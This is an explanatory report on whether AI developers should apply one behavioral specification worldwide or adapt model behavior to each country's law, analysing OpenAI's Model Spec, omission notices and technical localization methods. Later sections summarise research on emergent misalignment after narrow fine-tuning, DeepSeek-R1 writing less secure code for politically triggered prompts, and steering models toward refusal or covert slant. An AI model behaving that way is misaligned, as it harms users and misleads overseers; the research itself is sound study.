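# One global behavioral specification or country-specific behavior for deployed AI models

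## What are developers choosing between?

A company that offers an AI model in many countries has to decide whether the model should behave the same way in all of them. Each country is a jurisdiction, a territory with its own law, as are US states and the European Union. These laws differ on what a company may publish, whose data it may process and what its products may do. The same answer can be a crime in one jurisdiction and protected speech in another. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that anyone can easily move a model from one jurisdiction to another, but the move may change whether training or deploying it is legal.

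Search engines and social networks faced the same choice earlier. According to Chatham House's *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation* (2024), US platforms grew up with little liability for what their users posted and wrote their own rules, and tension followed as they spread abroad. Some companies responded by blocking a type of content only in certain places, and some US news sites shut out European readers rather than comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, according to *Regional Considerations* by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). AI developers can also change what their models write, an option those companies mostly lacked because other people wrote the content they hosted or linked to.

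### Specification, usage policy and law

A behavioral specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, which the developer uses in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is one example. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is another. It sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models and states that it is the final authority on them.

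Both companies present these documents as targets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why a model falls short: training lags behind revisions of the text, no training process covers every situation, and a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. A specification is therefore good evidence of how a developer intends a model to behave for users in a given country, but weaker evidence of how it actually behaves.

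A usage policy is a set of rules for customers, including rules on what they may do with a model's answers. Businesses that build products on Claude must agree to Anthropic's usage policies, and in doing so, Askell and colleagues explain, they take on responsibility for appropriate use of the model on their platforms. A behavioral specification covers how the model itself should respond. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the specification calls for an answer. A thief could use the same list, but OpenAI treats that as misuse by a person, who may lose their account under its usage policies.

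Law differs from both in who writes it and whom it binds. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems that follow legal rules, contrasts company-written specifications with legal rules, which come from public and accountable institutions, at least in democracies. Present law places duties on the people and companies that build or use AI, not on the model itself. A developer's legal exposure is the same whether or not it writes "obey local law" into its specification.

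It is often unclear which country's law applies to an AI system. According to Kolt and colleagues, it could depend on the location of the servers, the developer, the deploying business, the user or anyone affected by the system's actions. For now, we assume that the user's location determines which law applies.

One model can behave differently for different users even though they all share the same parameters, the numbers set by training, because its output also depends on the text that comes with the question. The provider can add a system message, which users usually don't see, that states which country the user is in and which rule applies there. It can also filter the question or the draft answer, or turn off a tool such as web search. A developer that wants uniform behavior therefore has to choose it, even with a single model.

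### Four policies

The simplest policy is for the developer to set its own standard of good behavior and apply it everywhere, whatever the local law. Users in restrictive countries get answers they might not find elsewhere, perhaps at some legal risk to themselves. Users in permissive countries may lose lawful answers because a foreign company disapproves of them. The developer has only one specification to write, train on and test, but it risks fines or a block wherever its standard breaks the law. The legislature's decision has no effect on a widely used product. How much this matters depends on the state. The argument from legitimacy that Kolt and colleagues make has real force where an elected parliament passed the law after open debate, but much less where the government is protecting itself from criticism.

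A developer might instead write one standard strict enough to meet every country's law, so that it never needs to know where a user is. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework that adapts US risk-management guidance to Canada's overlapping federal and provincial rules, recommends a similar approach called "prudent compliance", in which an organization satisfies every requirement that might apply to it instead of working out the legal minimum. It argues that the minimum is hard to identify when nobody has tested the laws in court. It also argues that Canadian requirements mostly don't conflict, so comprehensive controls cost less than the legal analysis needed to avoid some of them.

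That reasoning suits duties such as record-keeping, but it suits content bans badly. Keeping an extra record takes nothing away from users, whereas an extra ban removes an answer for every user in the world, and users in the countries with the fewest legal restrictions lose the most. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Framing Brief* on the geographic scope of content restrictions suggests that scope could form part of the usual test of whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate. A global ban adopted to satisfy one government would have trouble passing that test. The ban gives the strict state influence over people it does not govern (similar to the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU) and subjects residents of permissive states to another country's prohibition.

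Under a common minimum with local variation, the developer fixes a core that holds everywhere and adjusts the rest by country. OpenAI announced such a policy in February 2026. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localization to change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. When the law forces an omission in a consumer product such as ChatGPT, the user is to receive an omission notice, which says that content is missing, what kind, and why. Users in strict countries get less than users elsewhere, and without a notice they may not know it. The developer has to follow the law in each place, establish where its users are, and test each variation separately. It also can no longer tell a government that it never varies its model by country, so it must explain why it will not do so again. The state gets its law applied at home, except where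 that law conflicts with the core.

The remaining policy is to withhold the model, or some feature of it, from a jurisdiction. The US news sites that shut out Europeans had mostly American readers, TSPA notes, and faced either expensive redevelopment or the risk of large fines, so they lost little by leaving. A company that hopes to sell everywhere would lose more. Users lose the whole service, including uses that no law prohibits. The state keeps its law intact but goes without the product, which can be a serious loss because, as OpenAI observes, only a small number of countries are in a position to develop frontier models themselves. An open-weight model is also hard to withhold completely, because anyone can download its parameters and run it.

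### How laws and specifications collide

Which of these policies will work depends on how the law and the specification relate. There are four cases.

- The law forbids more than the specification does. The model would answer, and the law prohibits the answer. The developer can comply by having the model refuse, that is, state openly that it will not answer.
- The law permits more than the specification does. The developer can keep its own limit, because permission to give an answer is rarely a duty to give it.
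- The law compels what the specification forbids. Refusing does not help here, since the refusal is itself the offense.
- Two countries' laws contradict each other: one requires what the other prohibits.

Whether two rules conflict can depend on whether they require an act or only permit it. *Validity and Legal Conflicts* (Munzer, 1973) gives the example of a doctor who comes across an injured person on the road. If one rule requires doctors to treat such people and another prohibits it, she breaks a rule whatever she does. If the first rule only permits treatment, she can avoid breaking either rule by not treating the person. Munzer adds that the rules still conflict when professional ethics and public policy strongly favor treatment, even though walking past breaks no legal duty.

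A national constitution that protects political speech usually leaves a private company free to stay silent, so a model that cautiously declines to answer is lawful there. Declining may still be a serious failing, for instance when someone asks how to stay safe in an emergency.

The US Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), an antitrust case about conduct abroad. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, the majority would consider dismissing such a case out of respect for another country's law only if that law required what US law prohibited. British law did not require the conduct, so the claims went ahead. The ruling concerned antitrust, but a developer that tried to excuse a breach in one country by showing that another country allows the behavior would meet the same objection.

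A single global standard can satisfy every country's law only if no country requires what another forbids. Suppose the standard fixes the set of things a model does when asked, the same for every user. To comply everywhere, that set must include everything any country requires and nothing any country forbids. If one country requires an act that another forbids, the model would have to both do it and not do it, which is impossible. If no laws conflict in this way, the model can comply everywhere by doing everything that no country forbids.

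A global standard strict enough to satisfy every country's laws looks more workable than it is. If those laws only prohibit things, such a standard always exists, because a model that refused every request would break none of them. But each added country can only reduce what the model may do, and if one country requires speech that another bans, no single standard can comply with both.

Local variation avoids the problem by dropping the assumption that S is the same for everyone. Most laws apply to users on the state's own territory, so the model can do in one country what it must not do in another. The contradiction returns if a country asserts that its law applies worldwide. Local variation also can't resolve a conflict between what a government requires and what the developer's fixed core forbids, because the core acts like the law of one more country.

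### A banned party in three countries

In an invented example, two of three neighboring countries have banned an opposition party, the Lantern Party. A user in each of the three countries asks the same model what the party stands for and why it was banned.

In one country, the law forbids a chatbot to describe the party at all, even in the government's own words. In another, the constitution protects a chatbot's description of the party but doesn't require any company to provide one. In a third, any service that is asked about the party must give the interior ministry's account that it is a front for terrorists. The developer's specification requires the model to answer from independent sources and forbids it to state a disputed accusation as fact.

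| Policy | Country that forbids any answer | Country that protects the answer | Country that requires the official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own standard for everyone | Full answer; breaks the law | Full answer; lawful | Full answer, with the accusation reported as disputed; breaks the law |
| One standard meant to meet every law | Refusal; lawful | Refusal; lawful | Refusal; breaks the law |
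| Common minimum with local variation | Refusal with an omission notice; lawful if the law allows the notice | Full answer; lawful | Official account, labeled as the ministry's; lawful only if the law allows the label |
| Withholding where the law conflicts with the specification | No service | Full answer; lawful | No service |

The strict standard fails in the last column, however it is drafted. If the model gave the ministry's account everywhere, it would satisfy the country that requires it but break the law of the country that forbids any description of the party. If no country required the account, the model could lawfully refuse everywhere, but users in the country whose constitution protects the answer would lose it.

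Only the developer's own standard gives all three users a full answer, but applying it breaks two laws. The two governments may respond by blocking the service. Their residents would then lose access, just as they would if the developer had withheld the service, except that the state would have made the decision and the developer might owe a fine.

Whether a developer can keep the common minimum depends on how a country's law is worded. A ministry might accept its account under a label that names the source, or it might insist that the model state the account as fact. If it insists, the developer must break the law, break its own minimum or leave the country. The country that forbids certain facts poses a smaller version of this problem if it also bans the omission notice, because the model would then have to leave facts out without telling the user.

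A user in the country with the ban learns nothing about the party's program under either local variation or withholding. With local variation, though, she can still get help with a tax form or a medical question, and she at least learns from the omission notice that there is something to look for elsewhere. However, local variation also means that the developer is enforcing the ban.

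## What do developers' published rules say about local law?

OpenAI bases its policy of a common minimum with local variation on a short section of its Model Spec, "Comply with applicable laws". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models to operate within the law, including local law where it deploys a model for a particular place, as long as this is consistent with a list of "red-line principles". If the law requires a model to leave something out, the model must say so in the same response without revealing the omitted content. The model must also mark anything the law required it to add, such as the interior ministry's account in the Lantern Party example.

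The notice covers only omissions that go beyond the Model Spec's own limits. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb doesn't have to cite local law, because OpenAI forbids that answer everywhere. Some political omissions could therefore go without a notice. OpenAI also forbids content that praises or aids violent extremism, and a model might apply that rule to every question about the Lantern Party because the ministry calls the party a front for terrorists. It would then refuse without mentioning local law. That would be a mistake, since OpenAI allows factual discussion of such groups and gives a question about the Islamic State as an example, but the user couldn't easily spot it.

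OpenAI says it obeys local law because it wants to serve all of humanity, and operating legally furthers universal access to AI. That reason applies equally to an unelected ruler's decree and an elected parliament's statute, and the section does not distinguish between them.

### Which rule wins

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. The table shows the levels in the October 2025 version. It uses "business customer" for what OpenAI calls a "developer", a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's models.

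| Level | Who can override it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody during a conversation | No detailed weapons instructions; no private data about people; no political messages tailored to a specific group |
| System | OpenAI, through a system message | Comply with applicable laws |
| Developer | OpenAI, or the business customer where the rule is a default | A business customer's own instructions |
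| User | The user or business customer, by explicit instruction | Do not lie; assume an objective point of view |
| Guideline | The user or business customer, even by implication | No topic is off limits |

Root rules take precedence over local law. If a government required a model to disclose a private citizen's phone number, or to write messages that exploit one minority's fears before an election, the model should still refuse.

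However, OpenAI's honesty and objectivity rules rank below its legal rule. On rank alone, a law that requires an omission overrides the rule against misleading users by omission. The legal section itself provides most of the user's protection, through the notice and an instruction to avoid undermining people's ability to form informed opinions. The red-line principles add some protection.

The system level suits a rule whose content varies by country. OpenAI says it created the level so that it could vary rules by product and by user characteristics such as age, and a user's country is a similar characteristic. But this placement fits poorly with another part of the document, where OpenAI lists breaking the law among the things that root rules mostly prevent. The system level would also let OpenAI turn off the omission notice with a system message, and only its red-line principles restrict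 this.

### The red-line principles

OpenAI commits itself to three principles in every deployment of its models:

- Nobody may use the models for severe harms. The list includes violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance.
- Humanity should control how people use AI and how its behavior is shaped. OpenAI will not allow uses that exclude or manipulate people in a targeted or large-scale way, undermine their autonomy, or erode participation in civic processes.
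- OpenAI will safeguard people's privacy when they interact with AI.

It adds three more for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT:

- People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.
- People should be able to see the important rules behind a model's behavior and the reasons for them. OpenAI promises further openness when it adapts behavior significantly, for instance because of local law.
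- Customization, personalization and localization should never override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

OpenAI encourages business customers and organizations to follow its consumer principles but doesn't require it, reasoning that users can always turn to ChatGPT for a transparent experience. This reasoning is weaker for users in countries where ChatGPT is unavailable.

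These principles appear in the Model Spec's overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, and they carry no authority level. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI describes them as public commitments that extend to how it intends to train and deploy its models. Keeping them is therefore largely up to the company, and a model could follow every instruction it received and still be part of a deployment that violated one of the principles.

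OpenAI's promise about safety-critical information departs furthest from local law. According to the legal section, its models will still provide such information, add context or refuse a request where the red lines require it. If a government banned all reports of a chemical leak, ChatGPT should presumably still tell people nearby how to protect themselves. OpenAI doesn't define "safety-critical" in the legal section. Evacuation advice surely counts, but it's harder to say whether a list of streets where police are beating protesters does, and a government under pressure is likely to ban that kind of information.

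The scope of the principle on civic participation is also unclear. A law that stops a chatbot from describing an opposition party arguably erodes participation in civic processes. If OpenAI meant the principle that broadly, its models could never comply with such a law, and the notice procedure would apply to little political censorship. OpenAI probably meant to rule out something narrower, such as a campaign to keep people from voting, but the wording allows either reading. The answer matters a great deal because this principle covers every deployment, while the promise of openness covers only OpenAI's consumer products.

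The limit on localization also has a gap. It protects only principles above the guideline level, and "No topic is off limits" is a guideline. By rank alone, localization could override it even where no law required that. OpenAI illustrates the guideline with a question about Tiananmen Square. The correct answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and mentions that China censors the subject. OpenAI marks as wrong both a refusal and an answer that describes the square as a landmark but leaves out the killings. The objectivity rule, one level higher, would probably still exclude both wrong answers in ChatGPT, where OpenAI says that third parties' customization must not introduce omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

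### From a blanket ban to a conditional rule

The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, had a much blunter rule. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Comply with applicable laws" among the rules and separately included respect for applicable law in a broad objective to reflect well on the company. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes the rule's text, under which the assistant "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". He objected that this is not the law, at least in the United States. The rule's text went further than its heading, since a model can often discuss or even defend an illegal act without breaking any law.

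In the February 2025 version, OpenAI placed the rule at what it then called the platform level, above business customers and users (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). By April 2025 the wording was narrower but still absolute. OpenAI told the model that it must not engage in illegal activity, including producing illegal content. In a comment, it acknowledged that legality can depend on where the business customer and the user are. The section did not require the model to tell users when it left something out, and it made no exception for safety information. Read literally, it required a model to withhold any description of the Lantern Party in the country that bans such descriptions, without requiring it to mention the ban.

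OpenAI rewrote the section sometime between April and October 2025. It changed "must not" to "should", moved the rule down to the system level, and added the references to local deployments, red lines and notices. The most likely date is September 12, when, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the platform level "root" and raised it above the system level, which had previously had equal authority.

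Those notes summarize the September and October revisions, covering principles for AI agents, mental health and emotional reliance on chatbots, but they don't mention local law. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had announced that the company would stop writing a blog post for every revision and that readers could follow changes on the Model Spec's own site. A year later, OpenAI argued that published rules constrain change because they force any change to be explicit, but readers could find this change only by comparing the two versions.

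Later revisions dealt mainly with other subjects. OpenAI says the December 2025 revision added principles for teenage users and made minor edits, and that the August 2026 revision mostly made clarifications, for example on how a model should handle false premises. A copy of the December 2025 version on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, still has the exception for legal compliance in the red-line principles.

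The newest version, dated October 29, 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it philosophically and practically similar to its predecessor. A reversal on local law is therefore unlikely, but some sentences may have changed, so the October 2025 wording is best cited with its date.

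OpenAI usually aims to write the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior. The omission notice is now more than a year old, so models should routinely give it wherever a local law forces an omission. OpenAI has released test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible. Outsiders could write similar scenarios for local law by putting a statute in the instructions, asking about the banned subject, and checking whether the notice appears.

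### Can localization change the facts?

OpenAI's February 2026 post on localization looks stricter than the Model Spec. OpenAI writes there that localization will not override the Model Spec's binding rules, and therefore cannot change the substance or balance of the facts. That sentence has no exception for legal compliance. The December 2025 version of the Model Spec does, and it was still in force when the post was published, since OpenAI's release notes list no further revision until August 2026.

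The two conflict if taken at face value. Suppose a country bans any account of the Lantern Party's economic program, and ChatGPT describes only the party's history. The omission changes both the substance and the balance of the answer. With a notice, users would know that something was left out, but they still wouldn't have the missing information.

In the next commitment in the same post, OpenAI promises to disclose any content that it omits because of legal requirements, so it plainly expected such omissions. Perhaps, then, "localization" in the stricter sentence covers only the changes that OpenAI chooses to make to suit a country's language or culture, while legal compliance has a rule of its own. The phrase "binding rules" supports this reading, because the instruction to comply with the law is itself a binding rule, and a model doesn't override the rules by following one of them.

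However, the post opens by listing what makes AI locally relevant, and the list includes respect for local laws alongside local languages and cultural norms. Someone who read the post but not the Model Spec would assume that the promise about facts also covered changes made for legal reasons.

The texts can be reconciled only if the post promises less than it appears to. On that reading, OpenAI will not change the facts in ChatGPT from one country to another unless the law requires it, and will disclose any change it makes. This still rules out changing facts to flatter a government that asks for it without a legal requirement, which may be a more common situation than a clear statutory ban.

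In March 2026, OpenAI repeated the commitment without the legal exception, writing that in products such as ChatGPT it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. It attributed this commitment to the red-line principles, but the closest sentence in their December 2025 version is the limit on localization, which includes the legal exception. The March wording is also narrower in one respect, since it covers system messages but not further training or filters, which can slant an answer just as well.

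### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

As part of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. This is the easy case, because nothing in OpenAI's description involves a law that requires the model to leave something out. Even this kind of localization can affect balance a little, since a history syllabus determines which facts a student meets first, but the student can ask about the rest.

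The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, is a harder case. The news outlet Semafor reported in February 2026 on plans for a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's model for government use there, alongside the global ChatGPT with notices about legal restrictions. It also reported a hope that the government version would follow the monarchy's political line.

OpenAI's post from the same month commits the company to much less. In it, OpenAI names Estonia, says it is exploring pilots with other countries, and applies the universal red lines to all projects under OpenAI for Countries, its program for working with governments. It does not agree to adopt any government's political line. Someone's reported hope for the project is weak evidence of what OpenAI would build.

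The published rules provide for a global ChatGPT with legal notices. Whether they would allow the government version depends on where the political line comes from. If a statute forbids criticism of the rulers, the legal section applies, and each response that leaves something out needs a notice. If the government, as a customer, simply asks for a sympathetic voice, the objectivity rule applies instead. That rule ranks at the user level, so a business customer can override it. In OpenAI's example, a customer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies even though the person asking may not know about the instruction. OpenAI generally allows this, although its usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception.

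Oddly, a civil servant would then have to be told about an omission the law required, but not necessarily about one her employer had only requested.

The universal red lines set an outer limit. A model can draft a ministry's press releases in the ministry's preferred terms without crossing any of them, but answering voters' questions on the government's behalf while hiding its slant might well count as manipulation. The audience therefore matters more than the label "government use". It also matters who does the fine-tuning (the extra training that adapts the model). If OpenAI itself trained the political line into the model, it could hardly treat that line as an ordinary customer instruction.

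### What other developers publish

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids customers to use Claude to identify content for a government to censor. That would bar a ministry from using Claude to screen newspapers for censorship. The policy restricts only customers, though, and doesn't cover what Claude should do when local law forbids one of its own answers.

Claude's constitution comes closer. Whatever a business customer instructs, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. OpenAI's notice must also include the reason. Anthropic wrote its rule for restrictions that businesses impose, but the rule would presumably also cover a legal restriction that reached Claude through a business's instructions.

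Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, Meta's acceptable use policy for its open-weight Llama models and xAI's acceptable use policy all require users to obey the law. Like OpenAI's usage policies, they govern what people do with a model. They don't cover what the model will leave out when the law restricts an answer, or whether the user will find out. Answering those questions requires a rule about the model's own behavior, such as the one OpenAI publishes for its models.

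### When the state forbids the notice

Suppose the country that bans any description of the Lantern Party also forbids the omission notice. A government that wants people to forget the party has good reason to do this.

OpenAI's published rules do not allow ChatGPT to omit content without telling the user. The legal section requires this notice, and it allows compliance with local law only when that is consistent with the red lines, in which OpenAI promises users openness about the rules behind a model's behavior. ChatGPT must therefore give the notice even where local law forbids it.

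The Model Spec's legal section requires the notice "in each model response", and reading a public document that admits to legal omissions would not tell a user which of her answers was incomplete. OpenAI might still argue that such a document is enough, because the red lines name the Model Spec itself as the main means of openness.

The rules don't specify how OpenAI would act on that ranking. It could show the notice and break the law, have the model refuse the whole question, or withdraw ChatGPT from the country. Refusal is the most natural choice because the legal section mentions it as one way to uphold the red lines. But explaining the refusal would violate the ban, and refusing without an explanation would not give users the full notice. Anthropic's lower minimum would be easier to meet, since Claude could say only that it can't help with the question. Claude couldn't legally say even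 that if the law required the chatbot to change the subject as though nothing had happened.

OpenAI has promised less outside its consumer products. Its red line on openness doesn't apply to organizations that deploy its models, and OpenAI can override a system-level rule with a system message. A government version could therefore omit content without notifying users, and OpenAI would cross a red line only if the omissions amounted to something like manipulation or persecution.

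The notice can also be lost if a separate filter deletes an answer after the model has written it. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product. The model cannot add a notice once the filter has acted, so whoever runs the filter has to supply one.

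## How is a model made to behave differently in one country?

A chatbot combines a model with other software, and a developer can make almost any of these parts depend on the user's country. Suppose the user in the country that forbids any description of the Lantern Party asks a chatbot what the party stands for.

The app or the server first checks whether she may use the service, and rejects her request if the developer withholds the service from her country. Otherwise, the software assembles the text for the model, putting a system message before her question. This message can name her country and instruct the model to leave out the party's program. A filter, usually a smaller model that classifies text as allowed or forbidden, may also check her question at this stage and block it.

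Many chatbots then search the web or a set of documents and add the results to the text, a step called retrieval. A developer can change the answer at this step without changing the model. If the search index for her country leaves out the party's website and the foreign press, the model will mostly have the interior ministry's pages to summarize. In its post on localization, OpenAI limits changes to the facts but doesn't discuss search sources.

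The model then drafts a response, using either the same parameters as in other countries or different ones the software selected for the user's country. It may also call tools, such as an image generator, which the developer can switch off or restrict by location, as xAI did with Grok. Finally, an output filter checks the draft and can delete it.

Where a company stores and processes data is separate from how its model behaves. OpenAI lets eligible business customers have their requests processed in Europe, and new ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers can store their content there. This choice may affect which privacy law applies, but it doesn't change the system message, the filters or the parameters. A French firm that switches to European servers should get the same answers as before. A model that follows one country's speech law can also run on servers in another.

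### Instructions, filters, training and substitution

The cheapest method is a system message that varies by location. Software looks up the user's country and inserts a paragraph that the developer's staff have written for that country. Staff can correct the paragraph the same day and apply it to one country, one product or even one user. Processing the extra text adds a small cost to every request, and staff should retest the wording whenever the underlying model changes. The weakness is that the model may misinterpret the instruction. A model told not to describe the Lantern Party may refuse a question about paper lanterns, or answer one about the party's founder.

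A developer can add a separate filter for one country without changing the model itself. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a filter they built for Taiwan at Chunghwa Telecom's laboratories. They started with Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter from Meta, and trained it on about 16,000 prompts from Taiwanese chat logs and a discussion board. This took a single graphics processor and a modest amount of human labor. At least two people labeled each of the roughly 2,900 prompts selected by automatic screening, and people also checked the extra examples generated by a model. On 665 new prompts, the filter caught 94% of the harmful ones, up from 56% before this training, and blocked 0.2% of the harmless ones, down from 2.6%. A version trained on only about 1,100 prompts caught 98% of the harmful ones but blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones.

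The method used to filter content such as hate and sexual material should also work for a banned party. A small company or a ministry could afford it, and the developer can easily limit it to one country by turning it on only for users there. However, the filter only returns a yes or a no, so it can't shorten an answer or add context, and it has to run on every request.

Post-training produces a localized variant of the model itself. OpenAI adjusts a finished model for local markets because retraining from scratch would cost too much, according to Albergotti's (2026) report on the UAE project, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. The adjustment can, for instance, help the model make better use of the dialect samples in its original training data. The data for post-training can be cheap, since a few hundred examples or fewer are enough to change a model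 noticeably. Most of the expense probably comes later, because the developer has to host a second set of parameters, test it separately, and repeat the work for each new global model or leave users in that country with an older one.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tried a method between instructing a model and retraining it. They added a fixed set of numbers to the internal state of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, while it was writing, and this pushed it toward refusing. A developer could do this for requests from one country and not for others.

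The model normally refused 25% of the questions about world politics. Pushing it toward refusal raised this to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary requests, and to 72% with a modest effect. When the target was 100%, the model refused most ordinary requests as well. The push was derived largely from sensitive questions about China, so one derived from the banned topic itself might be more precise. Even so, a government that demands complete silence on a subject is asking for a much worse product than a government that accepts occasional failures.

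The bluntest method is to send one country's requests to a different model, often from a local partner, as Apple does in China with Alibaba. The partner has already trained its model to meet local rules, which saves the developer that work. But the developer then has to maintain and test two systems that improve at different rates, and its behavioral specification may have no influence on the partner's model. The method also can't be limited to particular topics, so someone who only wants help with a tax form gets the other model too.

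### What outsiders can detect

All of these methods can change a model's answer to the same question. An outsider can often detect a difference by asking from two countries, but it is much harder to tell which method the developer used.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more text related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 started refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues could date the changes but only guess at the reasons, and no one can tell from answers alone whether a company changed the parameters, the instructions or a filter. Someone could run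 the same test from several countries, but it counts only refusals to repeat a text, so it would miss silent omissions in answers to ordinary questions.

A different underlying model is probably the easiest method to spot, since its style and abilities differ on every subject. A filter may be recognizable because it returns the same stock message each time. A system message and light post-training can look identical to an outside observer.

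Anyone can run an open-weight model without the company's filters. The US security company CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Sometimes it planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then refused. Because there was no external filter, the restriction had to be in the model's parameters.

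### Training on one subject changes others

The effects of post-training are hard to confine to one subject. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answer each of 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked the copies about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. Another model scored the political lean of every answer from 0 to 1. On average, the right-leaning copy moved 0.19 to the right of the original model, and the left-leaning copy moved 0.17 to the left.

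Fifty answers to ordinary workplace questions, written in the voice of a personnel consultant who favors structural explanations, moved the model 90% as far left as the left-leaning economics answers did. Scores on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point for every copy except the one trained on false health claims. A developer who tested only a local variant's capabilities would therefore have missed the political shift.

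The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The same training moved Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, and GPT-4.1 moved only slightly on an existing set of opinion-poll questions. Mixing in an equal amount of general training data weakened the effect. A clear rightward shift remained in only two of ten subject areas, but the leftward shift shrank by only about half.

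Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting by putting five of the training examples into the original model's system message. The prompted model's economics answers changed almost as much as the fine-tuned model's, while its answers on other subjects changed much less. This is a good reason for developers to prefer a system message wherever one is enough. Prompting can also help them preview the effects of fine-tuning, since the prompted model usually shifted in the same direction as the fine-tuned one, though it didn't show some of the later shifts.

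Fine-tuning can have worse side effects than a political lean. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, while the original model never did. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear when the user in the training examples had deliberately asked for insecure code, for instance for a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than their content. If so, a developer might limit the damage by training a local variant on examples that state which law requires an omission, rather than on examples that leave things out without explanation, but this would need testing.

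Fine-tuning a model on even a harmless subject can change its political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that an Alibaba model fine-tuned to support certain regions' teams sometimes gave political answers far from those of the original model. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), fine-tuning on opinion questions about one topic made a model match its target better on almost every other topic. This effect would be useful to a developer that wants a variant to reflect a country's opinions generally, but not to one that only wants to comply with a single ban.

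Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to something like a shared character inside the model that training on several unrelated subjects brings out. Blocking that part of the model's internal state during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as an open question and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. Developers could use that design by training a second variant on neutral text of the same form and comparing the two variants.

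Some evidence suggests a similar problem in DeepSeek-R1, a model from China, where speech rules are strict. In CrowdStrike's tests, the model wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, but 27.2% of the time when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggests that training on Chinese political rules may have taught the model negative associations with words like "Tibet", but it doesn't know how DeepSeek trained the model. The true figure for Tibet is probably lower than 27.2%, because CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of words, with 250 answers for each, and highlighted one of the largest increases.

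### Why a topic is harder to block than a web page

A government that wants to block websites can give internet providers a list of addresses. A request either matches the list or doesn't, and the result is the same every time.

A model has no such list to check. The user can ask about the Lantern Party by name, or ask who founded it, which party's emblem is a lamp, or who came second in the last election. Chu and colleagues found that about 69% of the harmful prompts that Llama Guard missed used a style of mock question common on Taiwanese forums, which looks innocent to anyone unfamiliar with it. A filter that recognizes the local style may still fail when the user switches languages or asks the model to translate a foreign news story.

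People who share a language can still differ in what they consider sensitive. In its strict mode, Alibaba's filter Qwen3Guard blocked 21 harmless Taiwanese prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. A developer that used this filter for all Chinese speakers would apply one place's limits to another.

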